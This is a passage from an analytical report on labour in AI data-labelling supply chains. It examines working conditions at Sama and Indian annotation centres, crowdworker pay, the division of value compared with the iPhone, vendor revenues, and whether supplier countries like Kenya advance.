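Short contracts put pressure on workers to meet the targets. Managers said most employees had yearly contracts, but most of the workers the researchers interviewed had contracts of one or three months, and a few had contracts of a week. When a project shrank, Sama put people "on the bench", where they waited without pay for another project, sometimes for months. About 1,000 people were on the bench at any given time. One worker said renewals depended purely on scores. Sama did not need to watch for every lapse if workers already believed they would lose their jobs after a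 bad month.

The system also gave managers a lot of personal power. Several interviewees said that male managers had offered women jobs in return for sex, and that managers had declined to renew pregnant women's contracts to avoid paying for maternity leave. Detailed performance data evidently did not prevent this.

Many managers thought clients would demand this kind of discipline. When workers complained of fatigue, managers reminded them that they would lose their jobs if the client left. But Muldoon and colleagues also found that some of the better conditions existed because clients had asked for them. The researchers did not interview the clients, so it is unclear how much of the pressure came from explicit demands and how much from managers' guesses.

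Sama changed several practices after seeing the findings. Between August and November 2023, it gave the researchers evidence that it had raised basic pay to its own estimate of a living wage, made 12-month contracts standard and stopped using screen-monitoring software. It also introduced systems to end unpaid overtime. Follow-up conversations with some of the workers confirmed the changes. A vendor can evidently loosen some control without losing its clients, though Muldoon and colleagues note that two of Sama's investors were willing to accept lower profits than most would.

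### Two annotation centres in India

The Sama study shows what targets did to workers, while *Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) looks at how companies set them. Srravya Chandhiramowuli spent 160 hours between June and August 2022 in two centres that label data for outside clients. She sat beside annotators, attended training and team meetings, and talked with 30 annotators, eight team leads and seven managers. She also held nine longer interviews with senior staff.

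One team of nearly 100 people supported shops without checkouts, most of which were in richer countries. When the software could not tell what a shopper had taken, an annotator watched the video and corrected the bill. The client paid for a fixed number of people and told the centre each week how many it wanted on each shift. It usually wanted the most people at night, when North American shops were busy. In other projects, the client paid for a fixed volume of finished tasks.

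Before starting a new type of task, the centre ran a trial it called benchmarking. Annotators worked on a sample for about an hour, and the centre proposed their average speed as the target. The client had to approve the target and often asked for a higher one. On one mapping project, the centre judged 50 tasks an hour to be realistic, but the client expected 60 or 70 because it had tried some samples itself. Managers could not push back too hard because they were also asking clients for more work.

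The trial lasted only an hour at the start of a project, so it couldn't measure how much people slow down when they do the same task all day for weeks. Once the client had approved a target, team leads enforced it every hour. One told annotators that they could go to lunch only after finishing at least 25 items that hour.

The centres also logged every correction as an error by the person who had given the original answer. Periodic reviews can include context that a log leaves out, but these centres reduced each worker's performance to a single score from 1 to 4. The score combined productivity, accuracy and "goodwill", which included helping colleagues and not asking for too much time off.

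Two incidents show what the counts did not record. When an adult and three children went through a shop together, three or four annotators shared the job, each following one child on video to see what ended up in the basket. The system could credit the answer to only one of them. In another project, an annotator and her colleagues were unsure whether a product was a film or a video game. One colleague advised her to skip it, because a drop in accuracy would mean a meeting and a lecture.

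The second incident also matters for the client, because ambiguous items are often the ones whose labels would most improve a model, and the accuracy score gave annotators a reason to avoid them. The study covers only two centres and does not measure how many items annotators skipped, so it can't show how much this harmed the data. Taylor and Bain found the same problem in call centres, where pressure to take more calls made it harder to handle each one well.

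### Working inside the client's own software

Clients of the Indian centres received daily reports of tasks completed and hours worked. Some clients can see more. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a Sama employee in Nairobi, under the pseudonym Grace, who worked on Meta's AI systems until April 2026.

Grace's shift ran from ten at night to six in the morning. She checked in with a biometric scan and started Zoho, the program Sama used to record attendance. She said she did all her work in Meta's software and apps. Meta's system kept its own record of her productivity and bathroom breaks. In February 2026, a Swedish newspaper revealed that Meta's smart glasses had captured intimate recordings. That night, according to Grace, Meta emptied the work queues, and the Nairobi office received no more work. Sama later laid off more than 1,000 people.

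The account relies mainly on one worker, and neither Meta nor Sama replied to Arends before publication. If it is accurate, the 2023 reforms could have only a limited effect, because a vendor can stop monitoring screens while the client's records still show every break the vendor's staff take. Researchers who check only the vendor's practices could miss this.

### What an hour on a platform pays

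Crowdworkers have no monthly salary to protect them from rejections or waiting. Their hourly pay is

w = (p × n × a) / (1 + u)

Here p is the pay per task, n is the number of tasks completed per hour of work, a is the share of those tasks that the client accepts, and u is the unpaid time per hour of work, including time spent searching for tasks, reading instructions and taking qualification tests. The table uses illustrative numbers for three workers who all get $0.12 a task and spend 20 unpaid minutes for every hour of work (u = 1/3).

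| | Careful | Average | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks per hour of work (n)** | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| **Share accepted (a)** | 98% | 90% | 80% |
| **Pay if all were accepted and no time unpaid** | $4.80 | $6.00 | $7.20 |
| **Pay after rejections** | $4.70 | $5.40 | $5.76 |
| **Pay after rejections and unpaid time (w)** | $3.53 | $4.05 | $4.32 |

The average worker appears to earn $6 an hour but earns about a third less once unpaid time is counted. To bring that worker's pay up to $6, the client would have to pay nearly $0.18 a task. This amount of unpaid time is realistic. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) used a browser plug-in to record 100 workers on Mechanical Turk, and counting unpaid time lowered their median pay from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour.

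The fast worker earns the most even though the client rejects a fifth of the work, and would still earn more than the average worker at any acceptance rate above 75%. Rejection alone therefore does little to encourage care, which helps explain why clients also use approval rates and removal. These put a worker's future earnings at risk. They are much harsher penalties, and a badly written test item or an unlucky run can trigger them.

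The client and the worker control different parts of the formula. The client sets p and decides a. It also influences n, because vague or changing guidelines slow everyone down, and it can raise u by posting tasks at unpredictable times. The worker mainly controls speed and care, and increasing one tends to reduce the other.

### How much of this is new?

Remote piecework with built-in checks is almost two centuries old. Alkhatib and colleagues describe how the British astronomer George Airy divided long calculations into simple steps and posted them to young men who knew only basic mathematics. He paid them by the piece. Two people did every calculation, and a third compared the answers. These workers, called computers, had little contact with one another and lost their jobs at 23. A client that sends the same image to several strangers on Mechanical Turk uses much the same method.

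Arguments over targets are also old. In American factories, efficiency experts timed workers with stopwatches to set piece rates, and workers deliberately slowed down while being timed. The Indian trials serve the same purpose as those time studies. A client that has tried the samples itself is harder to fool, but it still sees only a short period of work.

History also suggests where piece rates will last. The share of American metalworkers on piecework rose from 11% in 1938 to 60% in 1942, then fell to 8% by 1961. One explanation for the fall is that managers could not easily judge the quality of more complicated work. Data work seems to follow this pattern, since platforms usually pay by the piece for simple labels, while companies such as Mercor advertise hourly rates for experts.

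Management without a human supervisor looks more likely to be new. Alkhatib and colleagues argue that algorithms have largely replaced the foreman in online work and are worse than people at judging subjective work and making exceptions. A crowdworker whose pay is docked may get only an automatic message, rather than a person to argue with as a seamstress had. But this applies mainly to platforms. In the larger Indian projects, each team of eight to ten annotators had a human lead, and Sama had several layers of managers. Alkhatib and colleagues suggest that more human management could ease many of the tensions, but the reports of sexual exploitation at Sama show that human supervisors' power needs limits too.

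Using the client's software at the vendor's site has a precedent in call centres, where outsourced agents often work in the client's customer database and the client can listen to their calls. In clothing, the factory owns its sewing machines, and a brand usually learns about the work from visits and inspections. In Nairobi, by Grace's account, Meta could follow individual workers and stop the work within hours. The technology has made an existing kind of control faster and more detailed. This closer control may matter most in deciding who is legally responsible for the workers, since Meta would find it harder to claim it knew nothing about their working day.

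The third candidate is the kind of label for which the client decides the correct answer. A brand and a factory can settle a disagreement about the length of a sleeve by measuring it, but no such measurement exists for two people who disagree about which chatbot answer is better. The client settles the question through its guidelines and test items, so a rater who disagrees with a test item is wrong by definition. Older industries also involved some subjective judgments, since call-centre managers scored agents' tone of voice and a fashion buyer could dislike a fabric.

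In preference work, though, the client is buying the raters' judgement. If raters learn to predict the expected answer in order to keep their jobs, the client gets its own opinion back and may mistake it for independent evidence. Checking for agreement between raters can have the same effect, because it counts against a rater who notices something the others missed. Some AI researchers therefore keep every rater's answer instead of only the majority's. That preserves disagreement in the data, but it doesn't protect dissenting raters if the vendor still uses agreement to decide who stays on the project.

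## How the money is divided along the chain

The workers whom clients closely time and score receive little of the final product's price. In the best-documented case from electronics, labour in China earned less than 2% of the price of an iPhone. Nobody has comparable figures for a chatbot, but contracts, payslips and company accounts show where a client's payment to its vendor goes. At Sama in 2022, about a ninth of that payment reached a junior labeller, while at Mercor in 2026 about two-thirds reached the contractors.

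### Who earned what on an iPhone

Kraemer, Linden and Dedrick (2011), in *Capturing Value in Global Networks*, estimated who earned money on two Apple products sold in 2010. They started from a market-research firm's "teardown", which prices each part of a dismantled device, and added their own research on suppliers. They split each product's price into each company's gross profit (its sales minus the direct costs of production), the wages of production workers, and the cost of materials.

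| | iPhone 4 | Share | iPad | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's gross profit | $321 | 58.5% | $150 | 30.1% |
| Identified suppliers' gross profit | $51 | 9.3% | $61 | 12.2% |
| Unidentified suppliers' gross profit | $29 | 5.3% | $27 | 5.4% |
| Labour in China | $10 | 1.8% | $8 | 1.6% |
| Other production labour | $19 | 3.5% | $25 | 5.0% |
| Materials | $120 | 21.9% | $154 | 30.9% |
| Distribution and shops | – | – | $75 | 15.0% |
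| **Price** | **$549** | | **$499** | |

If Apple had covered a doubling of Chinese labour costs from its own profit, its share of the iPhone's price would have fallen from 58.5% to 56.6%. The Economic Policy Institute's *Apple's iPhone profits dwarf its labor costs* argues that Apple could easily afford to treat the workers in China better. At Foxconn, which assembled the phones, 64% of workers said their wages did not cover basic needs.

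Kraemer and colleagues offer the figures only as a general indication. They could not assign $19 of the labour cost to any country, and if all of it went to China, the Chinese share would rise to 5.3%. Apple's gross profit has to cover the salaries of its designers and programmers, so shareholders do not keep all of it. The breakdown covers only the handset and leaves out phone carriers, which earned several times the handset makers' gross profit over a two-year contract.

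Apple earned more than twice as much on the phone as on the tablet, while labour in China earned about the same on each. The product's profitability therefore did not determine the workers' pay.

### Buyer power, poverty chains and productivity

Lead firms do not always capture a large share of the value. Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden, in *Who profits from innovation in global value chains?*, found that Apple captured a great deal of the value of the iPod, while notebook computer makers captured a modest share of theirs. They attribute the difference partly to bargaining power and partly to what each company controlled. Apple designed the whole system, and had a brand and a music store that rivals could not easily copy. Notebook makers bought their processors and operating systems from the same suppliers as their competitors, Intel and Microsoft. Dedrick and Kraemer (2017), in *Intangible assets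 and value capture in global value chains*, similarly attribute Apple's hold on smartphone profits to its intellectual property, as well as to high prices and volume.

Milberg and Winkler's argument is about suppliers, at the other end of the chain. Lead firms encourage competition among suppliers, which also creates spare capacity, as Tubaro and colleagues point out, so a supplier that asks for a higher price loses the order. This keeps prices and wages low, and suppliers never earn enough to move into better work.

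The development scholar Benjamin Selwyn goes further and argues that firms from rich countries exploit workers in poor countries, sometimes paying them less than it costs to live. He denies that these workers earn less because they produce less. He calls the chains "global poverty chains" because he thinks joining one does not lift workers out of poverty.

The mainstream reply is that wages depend on productivity across the whole economy. A barber in Nairobi cuts hair about as fast as one in Paris, but earns far less because other employers in Nairobi pay little. On this view, a foreign client that pays slightly more than local employers does workers some good, even if the pay looks very low from abroad.

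A standard formula helps to separate these positions. An employer with some power over wages pays

w = v / (1 + 1/e)

Here v is what an extra hour of work adds to the employer's revenue, and e is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows when pay rises by 1%. If e is 9, workers receive 90% of v, and if e is 1, they receive half. People who blame low pay on productivity think v is low in poor countries, while Selwyn thinks v is much the same everywhere and workers get a small part of it. Milberg and Winkler's argument complicates the measurement, because a client that negotiates a lower price from the vendor also lowers v. Measured productivity would then be low even if the staff worked as fast and as well as anyone.

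China offers a rough test of how much it matters that workers have other jobs available locally. Factory wages there roughly tripled between 2005 and 2016, while Apple remained a very powerful buyer. Workers could demand more because other employers wanted them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that such chains always keep workers poor, although wages might have risen faster if buyers had been less powerful.

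### What reached Sama's workers

The clearest figures for AI come from contracts that OpenAI signed with Sama in late 2021. Sama's staff in Kenya read and labelled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) reviewed contracts and payslips and interviewed four of the workers for *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*.

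OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Junior labellers took home between $1.32 and $1.44, and the analysts who checked their work up to $2.

- Junior labeller: $1.32 / $12.50 = 10.6%, rising to 11.5% with all targets met
- Quality analyst: $2.00 / $12.50 = 16%

Sama disputed these wages, saying workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, or 12% to 30% of the rate. It also said the $12.50 covered infrastructure, benefits, and the pay of analysts and team leaders. That is a fair objection to comparing one labeller's pay with the whole rate, but including the other staff changes the result only moderately. If Sama billed only for labellers' hours, and ten labellers on $1.40 an hour shared two analysts on $2 and a leader on $3.74, together they would take home $21.74 of every $125 from OpenAI, or 17%. Taxes and benefits would raise labour's share somewhat. The rest went on offices,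 management, sales and whatever profit Sama made, and outsiders can't divide it further without Sama's accounts.

Low productivity is a poor explanation for these wages. OpenAI would not have agreed to pay $12.50 for an hour of labelling that was worth only $2 to it. Fairwork also found that crowdworkers in poorer countries perform as well as others on the same tasks. Where quality does suffer, as it may have in Venezuela, the cause may be poverty itself, because workers with low earnings struggle to buy better equipment.

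Poor local alternatives explain more of the low pay. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time, so Sama was recruiting where even the legal minimum for office work was low. The labellers took home slightly less than that, though the comparison is a little unfair because their figure is after tax. When Sama ended the project, most of the team moved to work without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit material, and others lost their jobs. One employee recalled telling managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families", but all four workers Perrigo interviewed said it had scarred them mentally.

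The more recent figure is no higher. Grace, the Sama employee whom Arends interviewed, earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings a month in 2026, about $230 before tax, after more than a decade at the company. Over a month of five-day weeks with eight-hour shifts, that is

$230 / 173 hours ≈ $1.33 an hour

A junior labeller on the OpenAI project had a basic salary of 21,000 shillings, which the bonus raised to nearly 30,000. Four years later, Grace's pay was higher than that basic salary and about the same as the total with the bonus, although Kenyan prices had risen. Arends describes Grace's pay as below subsistence level, which Selwyn calls super-exploitation, and it was well under half the Kenyan average. Grace made about $10.60 a day, but Kenyan data labellers often make just a few dollars a day, according to *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026).

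These wages support Selwyn's description of poverty more than his explanation of it. Data workers in Madagascar earn about as much as others in local outsourcing, and those on platforms in Egypt earn slightly more per hour than the national average. If clients' power were the main cause of low pay, data workers should earn noticeably less than people in the same city whose employers have no foreign clients. Kenya may be such a case, but the average wage there includes managers and civil servants, so it is a poor guide to what Grace could have earned elsewhere.

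### What the vendors keep

Vendors' revenues show roughly how much clients spend, although most vendors are private and publish little.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surge AI** | Over $1 billion | Not known | Not known |
| **Scale AI** | $870 million | A record, amount not given | Not known |
| **Mercor** | Small | About $361 million | $614 million in six months |

The figure for Surge is what the company told its staff, according to Ben's Bites' *A look at Scale AI rival Surge AI*, which adds that Surge had always been profitable. Scale AI (2026) says 2025 was its highest-revenue year and mentions over $1 billion in new business. But new business can include contracts that bring in money later, and part of Scale's came from building applications.

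Weinberg and Hornstein's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which draws on financial documents, reports that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies 2025 revenue of about $361 million. The investment-research firm Sacra estimates that revenue was running at $3 billion a year by the end of October. These figures are gross, so they include the money Mercor pays its contractors.

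Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same documents. In the first half of 2026 this came to about $410 million, which left Mercor with about $205 million before staff pay and other overheads.

At the same stage of the iPhone supply chain, after paying for materials, Apple's suppliers had $109 per phone to divide between wages and gross profit.

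| | Suppliers received | Production workers received | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **iPhone 4, 2010** | $109 a phone | $29 | 27% |
| **OpenAI's contract with Sama, 2021–22** | $12.50 an hour | $1.32 to $2.00 | 11–16% |
| **Mercor, first half of 2026** | $614 million | About $410 million | 67% |

The Sama wages are after tax, so the workers' true share was somewhat higher. Even so, Sama's labellers received a smaller share of the supplier's income than the people who made the iPhone and its components, although a labelling office needs far less machinery than a chip plant. Mercor's contractors received a much larger share, partly because they supply things that Sama has to buy, such as computers, workspace and health insurance. They also bear the cost of weeks without work. Many have scarce skills too, and a lawyer offered a ninth of the client's rate would probably turn the work down.

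Mercor's accounts raise a problem for the buyer-power explanation. AI developers provided 91% of its revenue, so they should be able to hold down its margin, yet its gross margin rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, announced that investors had put in $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. They would probably not have invested if they expected a few clients to take all the profit. When demand grows this fast, developers compete for vendors as much as the reverse. Vendors that clients can easily replace are in a weaker position, as Appen's loss of Google shows.

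Competition is stronger among the workers. Sacra reports that Surge has about 130 employees and 50,000 contractors, so its $1 billion in revenue comes to $7.7 million per employee but only $20,000 per contractor, and that $20,000 includes the share Surge keeps. The most successful vendors resemble small lead firms because they have the client relationships and many interchangeable workers. Mercor's pay cut on its general work for Meta shows how little control these workers have over their rates.

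Mercor forecasts a gross margin of 46% next year and 56% by 2030. If pay remains its main direct cost, the contractors' share of revenue would fall from two-thirds to about 44%. Pay rates need not fall, because Mercor also expects to earn most of its money from ordinary companies by then and may sell them services that use less labour. But if the margin rose while rates stayed the same, growth would still benefit Mercor more than the contractors.

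### From the vendor's price to the finished product

The remaining step is to find what share of a chatbot's revenue goes to data workers, as Kraemer and colleagues did for assembly. Disclosed figures cover only part of the spending. AI developers spent about $559 million at Mercor in the first half of 2026 (91% of $614 million). Google spent $150 million at Scale in 2024, or 0.04% of its parent company Alphabet's $350 billion revenue, but this percentage means little because most of that revenue came from advertising.

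OpenAI put the value of the labelling contracts for its filter at about $150,000, which would buy 12,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. At $1.32 to $2 an hour, the workers took home between $16,000 and $24,000 in total. ChatGPT had more than a million users within a week, so the labelling cost OpenAI at most 15 cents per user, of which around 2 cents went to the workers. The cost per user kept falling as more people signed up, whereas every additional iPhone has to be assembled. These figures cover only the filter and exclude the many other people who wrote and ranked answers for ChatGPT.

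A proper breakdown would need each developer's total spending on human data, including on its own staff, and the prices it pays each vendor. It would also need a way to divide revenue between products that share a model. Developers rarely publish any of this. The price Meta paid Sama for an hour of Grace's work, for example, is not public.

AI developers may not capture most of the value. Apple earned its $321 from actual sales, while OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024. Much of the industry's money goes to Nvidia, whose chips most developers need. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia kept about three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit, and its data-centre sales of about $115 billion were some 60 times the 2024 revenue of Surge and Scale combined. Kraemer and colleagues described most electronics suppliers as at the mercy of lead firms and named Intel as a rare exception. Nvidia's position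 in AI is similar to Intel's. Developers may simply pay well for what they cannot get elsewhere, which most data workers do not supply.

### The text that nobody paid for

Paid labeling is a small part of the human work that goes into a language model. Developers first train these models on trillions of words, mostly copied from the internet, and have paid almost none of the writers. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the cost of paying people to write the same amount of text from scratch.

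They deliberately aimed low. Their imaginary writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. So

1,800 words an hour at $3.85 an hour ≈ $2.14 per 1,000 words

Paying people to write a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion. Kandpal and Raffel applied this rate to the training text of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024, and found that the text would typically have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. For GPT-4 the ratio was about 300. Several recent datasets would have cost more than $10 billion each, over five times what Surge and Scale together earned in 2024. At $15 an hour, the median wage for American raters, a $10 billion dataset would cost $39 billion. For three of the ten companies they examined, the cost would exceed a year's revenue.

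The estimate is low for good writing. It values the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, but the fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce. The estimate may be high for the web as a whole, because a word count includes advertisements and copied pages as if they were new work. More importantly, the cost of replacing text is not the same as what developers owe its writers. People wrote most of this text for their own reasons, and they still have it after a developer copies it. Kandpal and Raffel, who want developers to pay, acknowledge the argument that a model learns from text much as an engineer learns from a blog post, and nobody expects the engineer to share a pay rise with the blogger. They also concede that compulsory payment could leave only the richest companies able to train large models.

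Some owners of text do get paid. Publishers such as The Atlantic and platforms such as Reddit have sold licences to developers, though the money goes to the company and not necessarily to the people who wrote the posts. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. A novel is worth $150 by Kandpal and Raffel's method. But the settlement was about piracy, and the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

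The older industries have unpaid inputs too. Clothing chains copy dresses from small designers, often legally, because American copyright barely protects the cut of a garment. Electronics companies build on free software and on research that governments paid for. But a chain that copies a dress must still buy the cloth, and programmers who give software away choose licences that let companies use it. Most people whose writing ended up in a training set made no such choice. Search engines are a closer precedent, since they also copied the web without paying for it. They sent readers back to the sites they copied, though, while a chatbot can answer without doing so.

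The clothing, electronics, data entry and call centre industries have no unpaid input as large as the text used to train AI models. The similarity argument therefore applies to the people who label and rate data, but not to the people who wrote that text. No client ordered the writers' work and no vendor sold it, so any claim they have to the proceeds depends mainly on copyright, while a labeller's claim depends on wages and contracts.

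## Whether supplier countries advance, and how quickly contracts leave

Low pay at the start would matter less if it led to better work. South Korea made clothes before it made advanced chips, and Indian companies that once hired out programmers now run computer systems for many of the world's banks. If AI data work is ordinary offshoring, some of the places that supply it should advance in a similar way. There are few signs of this so far, and clients can leave within weeks.

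### Four kinds of upgrading

The usual classification of upgrading comes from Humphrey and Schmitz (2002), in *How Does Insertion in Global Value Chains Affect Upgrading in Industrial Clusters?*

| Kind | What the supplier does | In clothing | In data work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Process** | Makes the same thing more cheaply or with fewer faults | Faster sewing lines | Software that draws outlines for labellers to correct |
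| **Product** | Makes something more valuable | Suits instead of T-shirts | Medical scans instead of street scenes |
| **Function** | Takes on more skilled stages | Designing clothes or selling its own brand | Writing guidelines, building labelling software, finding clients |
| **Chain** | Uses its skills in another industry | Moving into electronics | Developing AI software |

Buyers have reason to help with some of these and not others. A retailer gains if its supplier makes better shirts at a lower price, but a supplier that designs and markets its own shirts becomes a competitor. Humphrey and Schmitz (2000), in *Governance and upgrading*, concluded that suppliers under a buyer's close control improve their processes and products quickly but have trouble moving into design and marketing. Schmitz (2006), in *Learning and Earning in Global Garment and Footwear Chains*, describes the same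 pattern in clothing and shoes. He adds that the evidence on who receives the gains is weak, so a supplier's progress may not bring its workers better pay.

### How East Asia and India advanced

*International trade and industrial upgrading in the apparel commodity chain* (1999), by Gary Gereffi, traces how Asian clothing companies moved beyond assembly, which meant sewing pieces together to a buyer's instructions. Many became "full-package" suppliers, which buy the cloth and organise the whole order. They learned much of this from the foreign retailers they dealt with.

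Governments did a good deal to help supplier countries advance. South Korea gave cheap credit to companies that met export targets, and its total exports rose from about $55 million in 1962 to $10 billion in 1977. Taiwan's government provided much of the money for the chip maker TSMC in 1987. Exporting clothes was not enough by itself. Bangladesh has exported them since around 1980 and has about four million garment workers, but most of its factories still sew to foreign designs.

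Indian software is a closer precedent, because it is also office work for foreign clients. In the 1980s, Indian companies mostly sent programmers to work in clients' offices abroad. The programmers learned how the clients' systems worked, and their employers gradually moved the work to India and took charge of whole projects. The government had paid for engineering colleges for decades, and from the early 1990s it offered software exporters tax exemptions and satellite links. By the industry's own count, exports of software and business services grew from about $6 billion in 2000–01 to around $200 billion in 2023–24. Employment grew from about 430,000 to 5.4 million.

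In both regions, local companies learned skills that many other clients would pay for. A labeller who masters one client's guidelines in that client's software gains far fewer skills that anyone else needs.

### Upgrading in data work

Process and product upgrading are fairly easy to find. Labellers now often correct outlines that software has drawn, and many vendors have moved from images to chatbot answers. iMerit, which began by hiring young people from poor neighbourhoods around Kolkata, has gone further and achieved functional upgrading. It bought a labelling-software company in 2023 and now sells its own tools along with specialised services such as labelling medical scans. However, iMerit has its headquarters in California, and it is unclear how much of the gain stays in India.

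Other vendors have added data work without advancing. The call-centre companies in Madagascar that took it up pay about the same for data work as for call-centre work.

The outsourcing company Cognizant tried to advance and gave up, according to *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* (Ahmad, 2026). Cognizant began in 1994 as the in-house programming unit of an American company, with most of its programmers in India, and grew into one of the world's largest IT-services companies. It also moderated content for Meta until 2020, when it left even though doing so was expensive. Ahmad attributes its exit partly to bad publicity about its moderation centre in Arizona and partly to Meta's control. The moderators worked in Meta's software, which also managed them, so Cognizant could not take over more valuable stages of the work.

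In Hyderabad, most of Cognizant's moderators moved to another large contractor. Ahmad argues that such transfers rarely help workers, because the new employer keeps the same surveillance, low pay and limited prospects.

Cognizant had advanced with clients that let it build their systems, but not with Meta, which kept its system to itself. This suggests that Meta's control held Cognizant back, not a lack of ability. But this is only one case, and Cognizant might have left even a promising business while it was under attack in the press. Content moderation also differs somewhat from AI data work, although Sama's labellers used Meta's software in much the same way.

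China's government is trying to build up the industry. In 2024 it chose seven cities, including Chengdu, Hefei and Datong, as bases for data labelling, and it later set a target of more than 20% growth a year until 2027. Many of the clients, such as Baidu and Alibaba, are Chinese, so the government can press them to place work in a particular province, whereas Kenya has no such power over Meta. This resembles South Korea's export policy, but employing more labellers is not the same as moving into higher-value work, and there is little public evidence on what these workers do next.

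African plans in 2026 were mostly about the number of jobs. Arends reports that Kenya's government celebrated a $10 million pledge from ADEC Innovations, an outsourcing company based in the Philippines, to create 2,000 jobs. Sama's plan came closer to upgrading. According to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, the company intended to concentrate on labelling and on evaluating models. Sama was closing down by November, before it could make much progress on the plan.

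### The case for the jobs

Governments want these jobs because formal employment is scarce. In 2018 informal work made up 83.6% of employment in Kenya, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*. In late 2019 unemployment among jobseekers aged 20 to 24 was 16%, about three times the overall rate. An office job with a payslip and health insurance is better than what most young people in Nairobi can find.

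Some vendors deliberately hire poor people, a practice known as impact sourcing, and claim that the jobs help them advance. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, describes the theory as a ladder in which workers build skills at Sama, leave for better jobs and make room for others. Vota once supported the idea, as did large donors such as the Rockefeller Foundation, which in 2013 pledged nearly $100 million to a programme for digital jobs in Africa.

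The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that began in 2017, described in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021). The trial divided 1,115 applicants to Sama's ten-day training course into three groups. A control group of 281 got no training, 286 took the course, and 548 took the course and received a referral for a job at Sama. About half of those referred worked there at some point. The last survey took place about two and a half years after the trial began.

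| | Control | Course only | Course and referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monthly earnings** | 13,440 shillings | No clear difference | 37% higher |
| **Unemployment** | 30% | No clear difference | 20% |
| **Hours worked per week** | 27.7 | No clear difference | 33.4 |

This is strong evidence that the jobs helped. Women gained most, earning 60% more than women in the control group, compared with 26% for men. But the referral group also worked about a fifth more hours, so their average earnings per hour were only about 13% higher. Most of the gain came from having a job or working more hours. The course alone did not help. After 16 months, people who had taken only the course were earning less than the control group, perhaps because they were holding out for digital jobs.

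Evidence for the ladder is weaker. People who had worked at Sama and left still earned more than the control group, which Atkin and colleagues take as a sign that the experience had value elsewhere. But the people who left may have been the most able. Sama's own figures are less reliable still. An outside audit in 2016 found that only 32% of the former workers in its sample had completed the company's follow-up survey. A survey of the same design produced the claim that 85% of former workers were employed or studying. If only 32% of people answer and 85% of them are doing well, the true share could be anywhere between

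0.32 × 0.85 ≈ 27% and 27% + 68% = 95%

depending on what happened to everyone who did not reply.

Grace, the labeller Arends interviewed, did not advance at all. After more than ten years at Sama, she said, "I should be very far by now but I am not."

Vota also points out that the people in the trial left Sama one at a time, while the company was hiring for a large contract. Nobody has measured what happens when more than a thousand people with the same skills start looking for work in the same city in the same month. The trial shows that a job at Sama was worth having while it lasted, but it can't show that such jobs help a country advance.

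### AI and the rest of the outsourcing industry

A worker who leaves data labelling might look for a job in customer service, but AI is changing that work too. *A Key Moment for a Growing Sector* (2026) discusses the Swedish payments company Klarna, which announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, equal to the work of 700 full-time employees. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began hiring people again. The article argues that AI will take over predictable enquiries and leave people with the unusual or sensitive ones.

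That would do little to help newcomers, who usually learn the job on predictable enquiries. Klarna's change of course is also weak evidence of what AI cannot do, because models have improved a lot since 2024. One company's experience can't show the effect on employment across the industry, but that effect matters to many workers. In the Philippines alone, about 1.8 million people work in outsourced services, far more than the known data-labelling workforce of any country except China.

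### Appen, Remotasks and Sama

Google ended its contract with Appen in early 2024. Appen's American raters had been helping to train the model that became Gemini, and a year earlier they had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after organising with the Alphabet Workers Union. Google said it was moving the work to new suppliers for efficiency, and it was reviewing many of its suppliers at the time. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the raters' pay affected the decision.

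Appen lost about 30% of its revenue, roughly $80 million a year, and the work stopped about two months after it announced the loss. Silva reports that Appen cut costs by $13.5 million and dismissed at least 100 employees. Most of the difference between the two sums was probably pay for online contributors. Appen did not have to dismiss them because it could stop sending them tasks, and the number who lost work is unknown.

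Remotasks, Scale AI's platform, left Kenya faster. In March 2024 it emailed its workers there to say it was ending operations in the country, and they lost access to their tasks. They were independent contractors, so Remotasks did not have to follow a redundancy process. It had no factory to close or client to consult, since Scale could offer the same tasks to people in other countries.

Sama's decline took longer. Meta had been a client since 2017, when about 1,500 of Sama's staff were labelling its data. On 16 April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi because Meta was ending a major contract. Sama had tried and failed to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) gives the notice period as six days, but The Standard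 reported that the layoffs would take effect at the end of the month.

Kenyan law requires severance pay of at least 15 days' wages for each year worked, as Tech-ish explains. For someone on Grace's salary of $230 a month, this is about $115 a year. If the 1,108 workers had been there for 25 months on average, as Sama's labellers had in 2020, the legal minimum for all of them would come to roughly

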